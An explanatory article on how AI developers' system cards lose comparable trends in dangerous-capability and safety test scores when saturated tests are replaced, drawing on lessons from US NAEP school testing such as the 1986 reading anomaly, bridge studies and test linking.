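# When saturated AI safety tests are replaced: losing the trend between model generations

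## What system cards report and what makes two of them comparable

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish them. Readers might compare successive cards to see how fast risky abilities are growing, but this has become harder since 2023 because models keep reaching the top scores on the tests. Developers respond by dropping a test, revising it or replacing it with a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

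Most of the numbers in the safety part of a card come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some are dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, breaking into a computer network or carrying out AI research on its own. A high score on these tests is a cause for concern. Others are safety tests, which measure behaviour, most often whether the model refuses harmful requests, and developers want high scores on them. Cards also describe red-teaming, in which experts manually try to extract harmful help, and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. The level of detail varies widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the entries range from numerical results set beside human and AI baselines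 to a mention of expert testing with no numbers.

Developers connect these results to decisions through safety frameworks, documents in which they commit in advance to certain responses. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which developers must strengthen their safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with only basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A card therefore tends to contain both scores and a judgment on whether the model has crossed a threshold. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests for what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "highly consequential decisions" about releasing models.

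### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so near its maximum that the score no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is among 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn largely from the model reports of major developers. It counts a benchmark as saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation. For example, a test on which every leading model gets about 30% has stagnated, and a better model may still score well above the rest.

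Their index uses the gap between the best score and the fifth-best. R is that gap divided by its standard error, and the index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models' scores become indistinguishable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The researchers put the standard error of that one-point gap at 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers label high or very high saturation.

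The "nearly half" figure depends partly on how the index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Without this discount, MATH-500 has a standard error of about 0.7 points and its index drops to roughly 0.14, which the study classes as low. In the study's own sensitivity check, removing the discount barely changes the ranking of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band, though most of the others move only to a neighbouring one. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a saturated test from one where models have stopped improving short of a perfect score. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score about 79%.

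The findings on test design may be the more useful part of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The study annotated 60 benchmarks on 14 properties, which Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in presenting it, group under task design, data construction and evaluation format. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturated share rose from 42.9% of tests less than two years old to 54.5% of those older than five, though this trend alone was not statistically significant, and tests with more questions were saturated less often. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the comparison is shaky because the two groups differ in age. Using open-ended answers or avoiding templated questions made no clear difference. Multilingual tests looked more durable only because they were younger. Keeping the questions private did not help either, but only four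 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

These are mostly general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so the 48% can't be assumed to hold for dangerous-capability tests. The finding about size does seem to apply to them, since they can be very small. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a developer's private bioweapons test with 33 questions. On a test that short, chance alone could easily produce the difference between scores of 30 and 33.

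Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be welcome, because it may mean models have mastered the task. Mastery is the goal on a refusal test, but on a dangerous-capability test it means the developer can no longer cite the score as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### What has to stay the same

Results for successive models form a series when a reader can validly compare one with the next. The model should be the only thing that changes, so five features of the measurement must stay the same: the test items, the grader, the scoring rule, the elicitation and the model version each name refers to.

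The items are the questions or tasks. Even an unchanged set can measure something different in a newer model if some of the questions have leaked into its training data, which is called contamination. The grader marks the answers and can be a panel of experts, a program or another language model. A stricter grader gives lower scores.

A scoring rule can matter as much as the questions do. A model that solves a task on one try in five scores 20% if a single try is counted, but 89% if any success in ten independent tries counts. The answer format can have a similar effect. Reed and colleagues report that two models tied at 59% on a pick-one version of a virology test but scored 35% and 44% when they had to identify every correct option.

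Elicitation is how testers try to draw out a model's best performance. It covers the prompts, tools, software harness, number of attempts and token budget (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then built a better harness around the same model, which exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt and all of them with several.

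Model versions are easy to overlook because developers keep updating a model after launch under the same name. OpenAI cautions in one 2026 card that its scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from the launch values. Model cards also routinely carry one score forward across successive releases as if nothing had changed, according to *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Fan, Li and colleagues retested three generations of each of four open-source model lines on a fixed set of trustworthiness tests, and the scores changed by much more than their no-drift baseline predicted.

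A reader of a card can usually check only part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, drawn up with the help of 23 experts. The checklist covers the number and type of items, the scoring method, the grader, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation. Reed and colleagues then applied it to three of the more detailed cards of spring 2025, and none gave a full account of elicitation.

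A shared test name is weak evidence that two scores are comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results, mostly outside the field of dangerous capabilities. It found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

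### How a series breaks

Imagine a developer that releases three models, M1, M2 and M3, some months apart. Its series can break in several ways.

- The developer retires a test. M1 scores 71% on a virology quiz, M2 scores 96%, and the card for M3 leaves the quiz out. It is tempting to assume saturation, but as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out, developers may also omit a test for reasons of strategy, cost or positioning.

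- The developer swaps the test for a harder one. M3 scores 40% on a new laboratory-planning exam that nobody has given to M2. Whether that is better or worse than 96% on the quiz is anyone's guess. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about the public tests that succeeded MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge: they pursue different aims and "cannot be placed on one timeless difficulty scale". Running M2 on the new exam as well would supply an anchor, something common to both tests, which the statistical methods known as linking need in order to put two tests on one scale.

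- The developer revises the test and keeps its name. Before testing M3, it throws out 30 of the quiz's 100 questions as ambiguous, so M3's 97% refers to a different set of questions from M2's 96%. The series survives if the card explains the cut and gives M2's score on the remaining 70. Without enough detail for readers to correct for the change, it is an undisclosed revision, and the same goes for a change of grader or settings. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers sometimes alter published benchmarks substantially without clearly explaining how.

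- The comparator is missing, or the developer has re-run it under new settings. A comparator is an earlier model whose score stands beside the new model's in the same card. M2's own card gives it 62% on a hacking test, and M3's card gives M3 80% and M2, re-run with a larger token budget, 74%. A reader who compares the two launch scores sees a gain of 18 points, where the like-for-like gain is 6. Re-running the comparator is good practice, provided the card says so. It does cut the new pair of scores off from everything measured under the old budget.

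- The developer redefines the threshold. When M2 comes out, the threshold for automated research is doing a junior researcher's job, and by the time of M3 it is doubling the pace of the whole laboratory. Both cards report that the model is below the threshold. Every score may be perfectly comparable here and the verdicts still are not.

A developer that moves to a harder test often has good reason to change the harness and the grader at the same time. Readers then cannot tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the model.

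### Why the trend matters as well as the level

Suppose a threshold corresponds to about 80% on some test and a new model scores 60%. That score is reassuring on its own, and it remains so if the two previous models scored 56% and 58%. But if they scored 15% and 35%, the next model may well cross the threshold, and the developer should already be building the safeguards it will need. Safety frameworks are designed partly to give this kind of early warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers test for precursor capabilities, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and rely on a "safety buffer" between the two. People outside the company need the warning too. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published results help them forecast dangerous capabilities and gain time to prepare defences.

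Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not think tests can reliably provide this. They argue that the buffer between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between two rounds of testing, or that the two may arrive together. This is a strong reason not to treat a flat trend as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason not to act on a steep one.

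Testers can never be sure that they have drawn out everything a model can do, so a score is at best a lower bound. If they fall short by about the same amount with each model, the trend between models is still roughly right, even though the individual scores are too low. That assumption is doubtful when harnesses change every few months, which is another reason to hold them fixed or re-run the comparator.

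Trends also let readers check a developer's judgement. A developer's conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold rarely follows mechanically from the scores, and some of the evidence behind it may never be published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the developer's assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. Outsiders cannot redo such an assessment, but with an unbroken series of comparable scores they can see whether the conclusion changes when the scores do. If scores triple over three system cards while the conclusion keeps the same wording, they can ask the developer why.

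Old tests should still be replaced eventually, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why. Let θ be the difficulty of an item, c the ability of the leading models and z, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the item has leaked or become a target for optimisation. The item's power to separate models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where φ is a curve that peaks at zero. An item therefore separates models best when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading models, and it becomes less useful as they surpass it. Replacement items have to match the ability of the new leading models, and few experts can write items that hard, so Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of replacements rises ever more steeply.

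If the imaginary developer had kept its virology quiz, the results might have run 96%, 97%, 97%. This unbroken series would not show whether the third model was slightly or vastly better at virology than the first. On a chart it would look like a plateau, which could mislead people more than a gap would. A saturated test can still reveal a fall, which is useful for refusals, but it gives almost no information about a dangerous capability that is rising.

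A model's answers to a saturated test show more about its ability than its score does. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions took items that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. They examined only correct solutions to those items by models from the following half-year, so accuracy could not affect the comparison. A language model compared these solutions in pairs with those of earlier models of known ability, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how the newer models would do on harder items. Across 16 models and four fields, including cybersecurity, the prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

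The method was much less dependable in some earlier periods. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Jumps like that are the most important ones for an early warning to catch. The method also requires full transcripts. The researchers worked mainly with open-weight reasoning models because developers of closed models do not consistently release the reasoning, and hiding it made the predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science.

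## What school testing learned about trends when a test changes

School testers met this problem decades before AI developers did. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a programme mandated by the US Congress, has tested national samples of pupils since 1969 to find out what they know and whether that is changing. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how its founders, who did not want test scores, instead reported the percentage of pupils who got each exercise right. They also published some of the exercises after every round for anyone to see. NAEP never reused a published exercise, so the record of results for that exercise ended once it was published. New exercises replaced the published ones, which made it hard to compare the average for one year's set with the average for the next.

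By the early 1980s the stock of old, unpublished exercises was running low. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which took over the programme in 1983, introduced item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. ETS treated questions as interchangeable indicators of an underlying skill, so in principle it could replace some of them and keep the same scale. This proved harder than expected in 1986, in the second round under the new design.

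### The 1986 reading anomaly

Between 1984 and 1986, NAEP reading scores for 17-year-olds dropped so far that the programme's own staff did not believe them. Scores fell less for 9-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops were real, the whole world would already have noticed a reading problem, as Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*. Officials checked with test publishers and state testing offices, whose own reading scores had not fallen. NAEP held back its trend report while it looked for a cause. Possible causes included the sampling, the statistics and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing.

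In ETS's first technical investigation, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out that changes in how ETS ran the test had caused the drop. They also could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data, because the pupils had changed at the same time as the procedure and nobody had taken the test both ways.

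The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel found the 1986 test had been given 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had asked pupils more background questions. The gap between weak and strong readers had also widened, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker readers most. The 1984 scores might also have been unusually high, because stiffer graduation requirements could have pushed some weak 17-year-olds to drop out of school before the test. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the decline was real and pointed to the move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel answered that curricula do not change that fast.

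In 1988 ETS gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils in the same year, so that any difference in results would have to come from the versions themselves. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990) reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they concluded average reading proficiency had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large apparent drop probably occurred because ETS had put the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. According to Haertel, questions had moved to other places in the booklets, and the questions around them affected how pupils answered.

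The 13-year-olds' original scores had risen slightly, but the 1990 analysis shows them falling slightly, along with those of the other two age groups. The change of procedure had apparently raised the 13-year-olds' scores and lowered the others', so adding a fixed number of points to every 1986 score would not have repaired the series. The slight decline means that Chall was not entirely wrong, although it was much smaller than the one she had set out to explain.

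Zwick and colleagues advised NAEP to use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Their best-known advice is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Even after the experiment, they did not fully understand the 1986 results. The programme left those results out permanently, and NAEP's official chart of reading trends skips from 1984 to 1988. Education Week (1990) reported that 17-year-olds had improved over those four years, so including the 1986 figure would have shown a sharp drop during a period of overall improvement.

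NAEP's staff caught the error because the result was so implausible. A whole country's reading ability changes slowly, and the other tests they checked showed no fall. If the same change of procedure had produced a modest gain, they would probably have published it in the trend report without comment. AI models improve so quickly that few, if any, jumps between two system cards look impossible, so a reader is less likely to notice that a new harness or grader produced part of the jump.

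### A separate trend test and bridge studies

*NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a "fundamental tension" between keeping the assessment in line with what schools teach and keeping it the same so that it can measure change. NAEP dealt with this by running two tests. ETS began giving a smaller, old-style test alongside its new one in 1984. After the anomaly, according to Kolen in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, NAEP separated the two programmes. The long-term trend test kept the same booklets, procedures and definitions of pupil groups, while the main test could change. In the early 1990s the main test changed so much that it was given new scales and trend lines. Campbell (1996), in *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress*, warned readers that results from the two tests could not be directly compared.

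NAEP's old trend line has lasted for half a century. In its coverage of a recent round, LA School Report could still compare scores with those from 1971, reporting that the average reading score of 9-year-olds was 10 points higher on a 500-point scale. But by 2016 NAEP had twice postponed the next round of the trend test, mainly for budget reasons, and it had ended the science series after 1999 because the content was seriously out of date.

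A question can also stop measuring the same thing even when its wording stays the same. Kolen recounts an example from the psychometrician Rebecca Zwick, a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier over the decade, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had got better at science. Contamination has much the same effect on an AI benchmark, usually more quickly.

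When NAEP has to change a test, it runs a bridge study, giving the old and new versions at the same time to comparable groups, usually with a smaller group taking the old one. If the effect of the change is small enough to ignore, the trend line continues. Otherwise the analysts estimate the effect and adjust for it, or start a new line.

In 2004, NAEP changed its long-term trend test and randomly assigned pupils to take the old or new version. It replaced dated reading passages, removed "I don't know" as an answer, stopped using audio tapes to pace the mathematics test and, for the first time, made special arrangements for pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. About 14,000 pupils in each subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test. In reading, NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* gives average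 scores on the old and new versions of 219 and 216 at age 9, 259 and 257 at age 13, and 285 and 283 at age 17. Only the gap at age 9 was statistically significant. NAEP concluded that the trend line could continue.

The small gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. To link the two versions, the analysts removed the pupils who had received special arrangements, set the two remaining averages equal, and then put those pupils back. Setting the averages equal removed any overall difference in difficulty between the old and new questions, so the gaps that remained mostly reflect the wider range of pupils tested. Comparing subgroups is a better check, because making the overall averages equal does not make the averages equal for girls or for pupils in cities. In reading, NAEP found only one measurable difference among the subgroups it examined, a gap of 4 points for 9-year-old boys.

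### How linking works

A bridge study is one way of linking two tests, which means putting their scores on one scale. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares linking to converting between temperature scales. Temperatures convert by a simple, known formula, but for tests the analyst has to estimate the formula from data, and two raw scores are not enough. If one group scores 60% on the old test and another scores 50% on the new one, the second group may be weaker or its test may be harder. To tell which, the analyst needs the groups or the tests to have something in common.

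In a **common test-takers** design, either the same test-takers take both tests, or two groups formed at random from one population take one test each. Ability is the same for both tests, so a difference in results reflects the difference between the tests. NAEP has to use random groups because the nine-year-olds it tested in 1984 have grown up. The comparison is easier for AI developers, who can give the new test to the earlier model if they have kept it.

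In a common-item design, two groups take different tests that share some questions, called the anchor. A difference between the groups' scores on the anchor reflects a difference in ability. After adjusting for that, the analyst can attribute any remaining difference in scores on the other questions to the tests' difficulty.

The second method depends on the anchor questions behaving the same way in both tests, which they did not in 1986. Ong (2019), in *Are All Cognitive Items Equally Prone to Position Effects*, tested this by giving groups of undergraduates the same questions in different orders. On both of the tests he used, questions became harder when they came later. The effect varied from question to question and was larger for long questions and easy ones, so an analyst cannot remove it by subtracting a constant. Florida had this problem with its 2006 reading test for third-graders,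 in which the anchor questions had changed position. The Buros Institute, which reviewed the test for the state, found no appropriate formula to correct for the move and recommended against rescoring.

Changes in elicitation can distort a trend between AI models much as fatigue towards the end of a test can distort one between groups of students, though fatigue itself does not affect a model that gets each question in a fresh session. For example, a hundred questions carried over from an old test are a poor anchor if the new model can use a search tool on them and the old model could not.

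Item response theory supplies the common scale. In a widely used version, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is its slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope says how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. A question with a steep slope separates test-takers just below b from those just above it, and one with a slope near zero hardly separates anybody. The curve is S-shaped, so it flattens out at both ends, and far above b even a large gain in ability adds almost nothing to the score.

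Turned round, the equation gives ability from a score:

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(P / (1 − P))

The scale has no natural zero. Only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) affects the score, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Two tests analysed separately, with no common items or test-takers, therefore give two scales whose zeros are an unknown distance apart. The capability indices that researchers have built for AI models depend on tests sharing items or test-takers.

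### A worked example

Suppose that all the questions on an old test have difficulty 0, all those on its replacement have difficulty 4, and the slope is 1 throughout. A developer releases three models, A, B and C, with abilities 1, 3 and 5. Each is better than the one before by the same amount. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model | Ability | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 4) |
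|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 5 | 99.3% | 73% |

The developer uses the old test for A and B, decides that 95% is close enough to the top, and tests C only on the new one. The scores in its three system cards are 73%, 95% and 73%. Because the last score comes from a different test, the two scores of 73% don't mean that C is only as able as A. C's score shows only that its ability is 1 above the difficulty of the new test, which the reader does not know. If that difficulty were 2, C would be exactly as able as B. If it were 6, C would have improved on B by twice as much as B improved on A.

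To resolve this, the developer needs only one extra run, giving B the new test. B scores 27%. Since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, B's ability is 1 below the new test's difficulty. C's ability is 1 above it, so C is 2 above B. The old test put B at 3, so the new test's difficulty is 4 and C's ability is 5. Progress from B to C was therefore as large as progress from A to B.

Keeping the old test would not have reliably shown that C scored higher than B. On a test of 40 questions, B's 95% is about 38 correct answers and C's 99.3% is between 39 and 40, a difference of less than two questions. If chance affects each answer independently, that difference is only a little larger than its standard error of about 1.4 questions, and B would equal or beat C in roughly one comparison out of five. On a new test of the same length, B would get about 11 questions right and C about 29, a difference more than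 four times its standard error.

Near the ceiling, a single question also has a large effect on the estimate of ability. A model that gets 38 of the 40 questions right has an estimated ability of 2.9, and one that gets 39 right has 3.7. A perfect score has no finite estimate, because any sufficiently high ability fits it. ETS ran into this problem in its first analysis of the 1984 reading data, where many pupils had answered every question correctly and others had done worse than chance. Haertel explains that ETS stopped estimating each pupil's ability and instead estimated how ability was distributed within whole groups of pupils. That method doesn't help someone who wants to know about one particular model.

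### When the new test measures a different skill

The example is based on the assumption that both tests measure the same ability and differ only in difficulty. That assumption is doubtful when developers replace a test with one of a different kind, as they often do. For example, they might replace a multiple-choice virology quiz with an exam in planning laboratory work.

Psychometricians reserve the word equating for the strictest form of linking, after which it makes no difference which of the two tests a score came from. Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five requirements for it in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000):

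- Equal construct: the two tests measure the same thing.
- Equal reliability: they measure it equally precisely.
- Symmetry: converting a score from the old test to the new one and back again returns the original score.
- Equity: a test-taker of any given ability has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to work it out.

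Even the two tests in the worked example do not meet all of these requirements. The old test hardly separates B from C and the new one separates them easily, so the tests are not equally reliable at that level, and a weak model is more likely to look as good as a strong one on the old test. Item response theory can still put both tests on one scale because they measure the same construct, but it cannot make their scores interchangeable.

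If the new test measures a different skill, the equal-construct requirement fails by definition, and equity and population invariance usually fail with it. A model trained heavily on laboratory protocols may do much better on the planning exam than its quiz score suggests, while one with a wide knowledge of published virology may do much worse. A conversion based on one developer's models would then give wrong answers for another's, and could do so even for the same developer's later models if the training had changed. Symmetry is the only requirement the analyst can still be sure of meeting, because it depends on the choice of formula. An ordinary regression that predicts new scores from old ones is not symmetric.

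In 1996 boys scored higher than girls on both of NAEP's science tests, but Kolen found a larger gap on the long-term trend test than on the main test. Divided by half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the gap for the median pupil at about age 13 was 0.34 on the trend test and 0.13 on the main one. A conversion table that was right for boys would therefore have been wrong for girls. The trend test used more multiple-choice questions, which may be part of the reason. It also sampled pupils by age, while the main test sampled them by grade, so the difference in content does not fully explain the result. These were both national science tests from the same programme, and they had more in common than a biology quiz and a laboratory exam do.

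No statistical method avoids this problem. *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020), published by the National Academy of Education, says that the central challenges the psychometrician Robert Mislevy described in 1992 remain, including working out how the evidence from different tests is related. An analyst can, however, find out when a link is failing if enough test-takers have taken both tests. Suppose the developer in the example runs both A and B on the new test. The old test put them 2 apart. If A now scores 5% and B 27%, the new test also puts them 2 apart, as expected if both tests measure the same ability. If A instead scores 24%, the distance is only about 0.15, so either the new test has a much flatter slope or it measures something at which B was never much better than A. A developer with only B's score would have had no warning of this.

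## 2023 to July 2025: repeated tests and the first breaks in them

OpenAI produced the longest early run of repeated dangerous-capability tests. It published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it ran many of the same tests on four successive reasoning models (o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and o3), often including the older GPT-4o for comparison. These models are now long out of date, but OpenAI still used several of the tests for GPT-5 in August 2025, when it announced a replacement for its standard refusal test.

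| Test | Scores | Fate by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making a biological weapon | Reported against pass marks | Kept, but "reaching saturation" |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions with images | GPT-4o 41%, o1 59%, o3-mini 53% | Kept |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols | o3-mini 23%, o1 similar | Kept |
| BioLP-Bench, also on lab protocols | o1 33–34%, o3-mini about 38% | Dropped |
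| Coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews | o3 near-perfect | Saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | o1 41%, o3 up to 71% | Kept, with a new harness |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning competitions | o1-preview 37%, o1 24% (medals in ten attempts) | Dropped |

The virology test comes closest to a consistent series because its questions and pick-one format stayed the same. o3-mini's lower score is unsurprising for a smaller model. On SWE-bench Verified, much of the 30-point rise could come from the change in harness. OpenAI tested o1 with a public harness because o1 could not run code or edit files, then used an internal one from o3-mini onwards. It also cut the set from 500 tasks to 477, and the 71% score is from a version of o3 without refusal training.

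Even the human baselines changed. The experts' consensus score on ProtocolQA is 57% in the o1 card and 54% in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025. The o3-mini card describes the 19 scientists who took the test in the same way and does not explain the difference.

### One hacking test in four cards

Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI used more than a hundred of them, at three levels of difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

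| Model tested | Card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, restated | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, near-final | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

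The first two rows come from OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, which covered o1-preview. Three months later OpenAI gave the model new scores, and its collegiate score went from 0% to 25%. OpenAI said the new scores differed "slightly" from the old ones because of an updated methodology.

o1 beat o1-preview's September scores at all three levels but fell short of the restated scores at all three. The restated scores are the fairer comparison because they appear in the same card as o1's, but a reader who recorded only each model's launch results would have seen steady progress.

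Before testing o3-mini, OpenAI repaired some broken challenges, fewer than a tenth of the set. It listed the older models' scores beside the new ones "for reference only". The repairs could in principle account for o3-mini's whole 8-point gain over o1 at the two harder levels.

It could not account for the next step, from 21% to 59% on the professional challenges. OpenAI credited o3's better use of tools and its ability to use long runs. Some of that may be elicitation, but a 38-point rise is hard to explain without a real gain in hacking ability. The gain probably came earlier than it appears in the table. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a web-research agent, released in February, that ran on an early version of o3. With browsing switched off, that agent had already solved 70% of the professional challenges, more than o3 itself solved two months later.

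### The model that OpenAI tested and the one it released

When OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, readers noticed that it did worse than its preview on several tests in its system card. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained on social media that the company had run its preparedness tests, which cover catastrophic risks, on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training). This checkpoint was worse at following instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, called this unacceptable because the card was supposed to establish whether the released model was dangerous. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later.

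On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the card that named the checkpoints it had tested. It had run the preparedness tests and the external red-teaming on a near-final checkpoint, and the refusal and jailbreak tests on the version released on 5 December. Mowshowitz was partly wrong, because he had assumed that the refusal results also came from the older checkpoint, but he could not have told from the original card which results came from which checkpoint. OpenAI had launched another version of o1 on 17 December, which the card does not cover.

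OpenAI's defence was that the later changes were small. It said that the underlying model was the same and that further training had improved how it followed formats and instructions, and it "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable". The hacking results give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI attributed o1's shortfall on those tests largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, and it then improved o1's instruction-following before release. The September card shows how much late training can matter, since the near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges and the final one 43%. The released o1 would probably have scored higher than its card shows. It may well have stayed below the threshold, but OpenAI published no scores that would settle this.

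### Saturation, and tests that disappeared without it

The long-form biology questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. OpenAI first wrote that the test was "reaching a point of saturation" in the o3-mini card. It repeated the warning for o3, citing as evidence that a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, scored above 20% at every stage. That is far from a full score, so OpenAI seems to have meant that models now passed the test's threshold. The interview coding questions had saturated in the stricter sense that models had no room left to improve.

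Saturation does not explain most of what OpenAI dropped. It reported ten chemical and biological tests for o1 and o3-mini but only four for o3, and it gives no reason for the cut in its account of the four. One of the abandoned tests asked models to operate biological software and order DNA. o1 and o3-mini had both scored 0% on its task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structure, so the test still had plenty of room to show progress.

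OpenAI changed its risk categories at the same time. The o3 card was the first under a revised Preparedness Framework, which no longer tracked persuasion, so OpenAI also dropped four persuasion tests. It had rated o1 "Medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk on a four-step scale. For o3 it reported only that the model did not reach "High" for biology and chemistry, which is compatible with either no change from o1 or a large one.

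A model's reported score could also change even when the test kept the same name. On StrongReject, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks, o1 scored 0.72 in its own system card but 0.97 in the o3 system card. OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques against each prompt for the first figure, while the second is the overall share of safe answers.

OpenAI handled one new test better. The o3 system card introduced the Cyber Range, in which a model has to break into a simulated network from start to finish. OpenAI also ran GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini on it, which gave the new series a baseline from older models. But no model could complete either scenario unaided, so those results separated the models no better than a saturated test would. o3 pulled ahead of the older models on the harder scenario only when the testers supplied part of the solution.

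### Claude's tests and the rule for passing them

Trends are harder to follow in Anthropic's early cards because the set of tests was growing so fast. The card for Claude 3, from early 2024, covered two or three biology tests in a few paragraphs. The card for Claude Opus 4, about 15 months later, covered ten biology tests in more than ten pages. Its cyber tests, as the Future of Life Institute lists them, included 15 challenges in web exploitation, 22 in cryptography and only four in attacking networks. The network challenges are among the few tests on which successive models can be compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them and Opus 4 solved two, which suggests progress, but four challenges are far too few to measure it.

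Anthropic's rule for passing a task seems to have changed. Its early plan for autonomy tests counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher with a little work. By 2025, it was scoring software tasks on single attempts, according to an outside review of companies' reports. The first rule gives a much higher score for the same ability. The tasks had also changed, so this is a change in how Anthropic scored a kind of test, not a rescoring of one published series.

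Google DeepMind's results show more directly how much the rule matters. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

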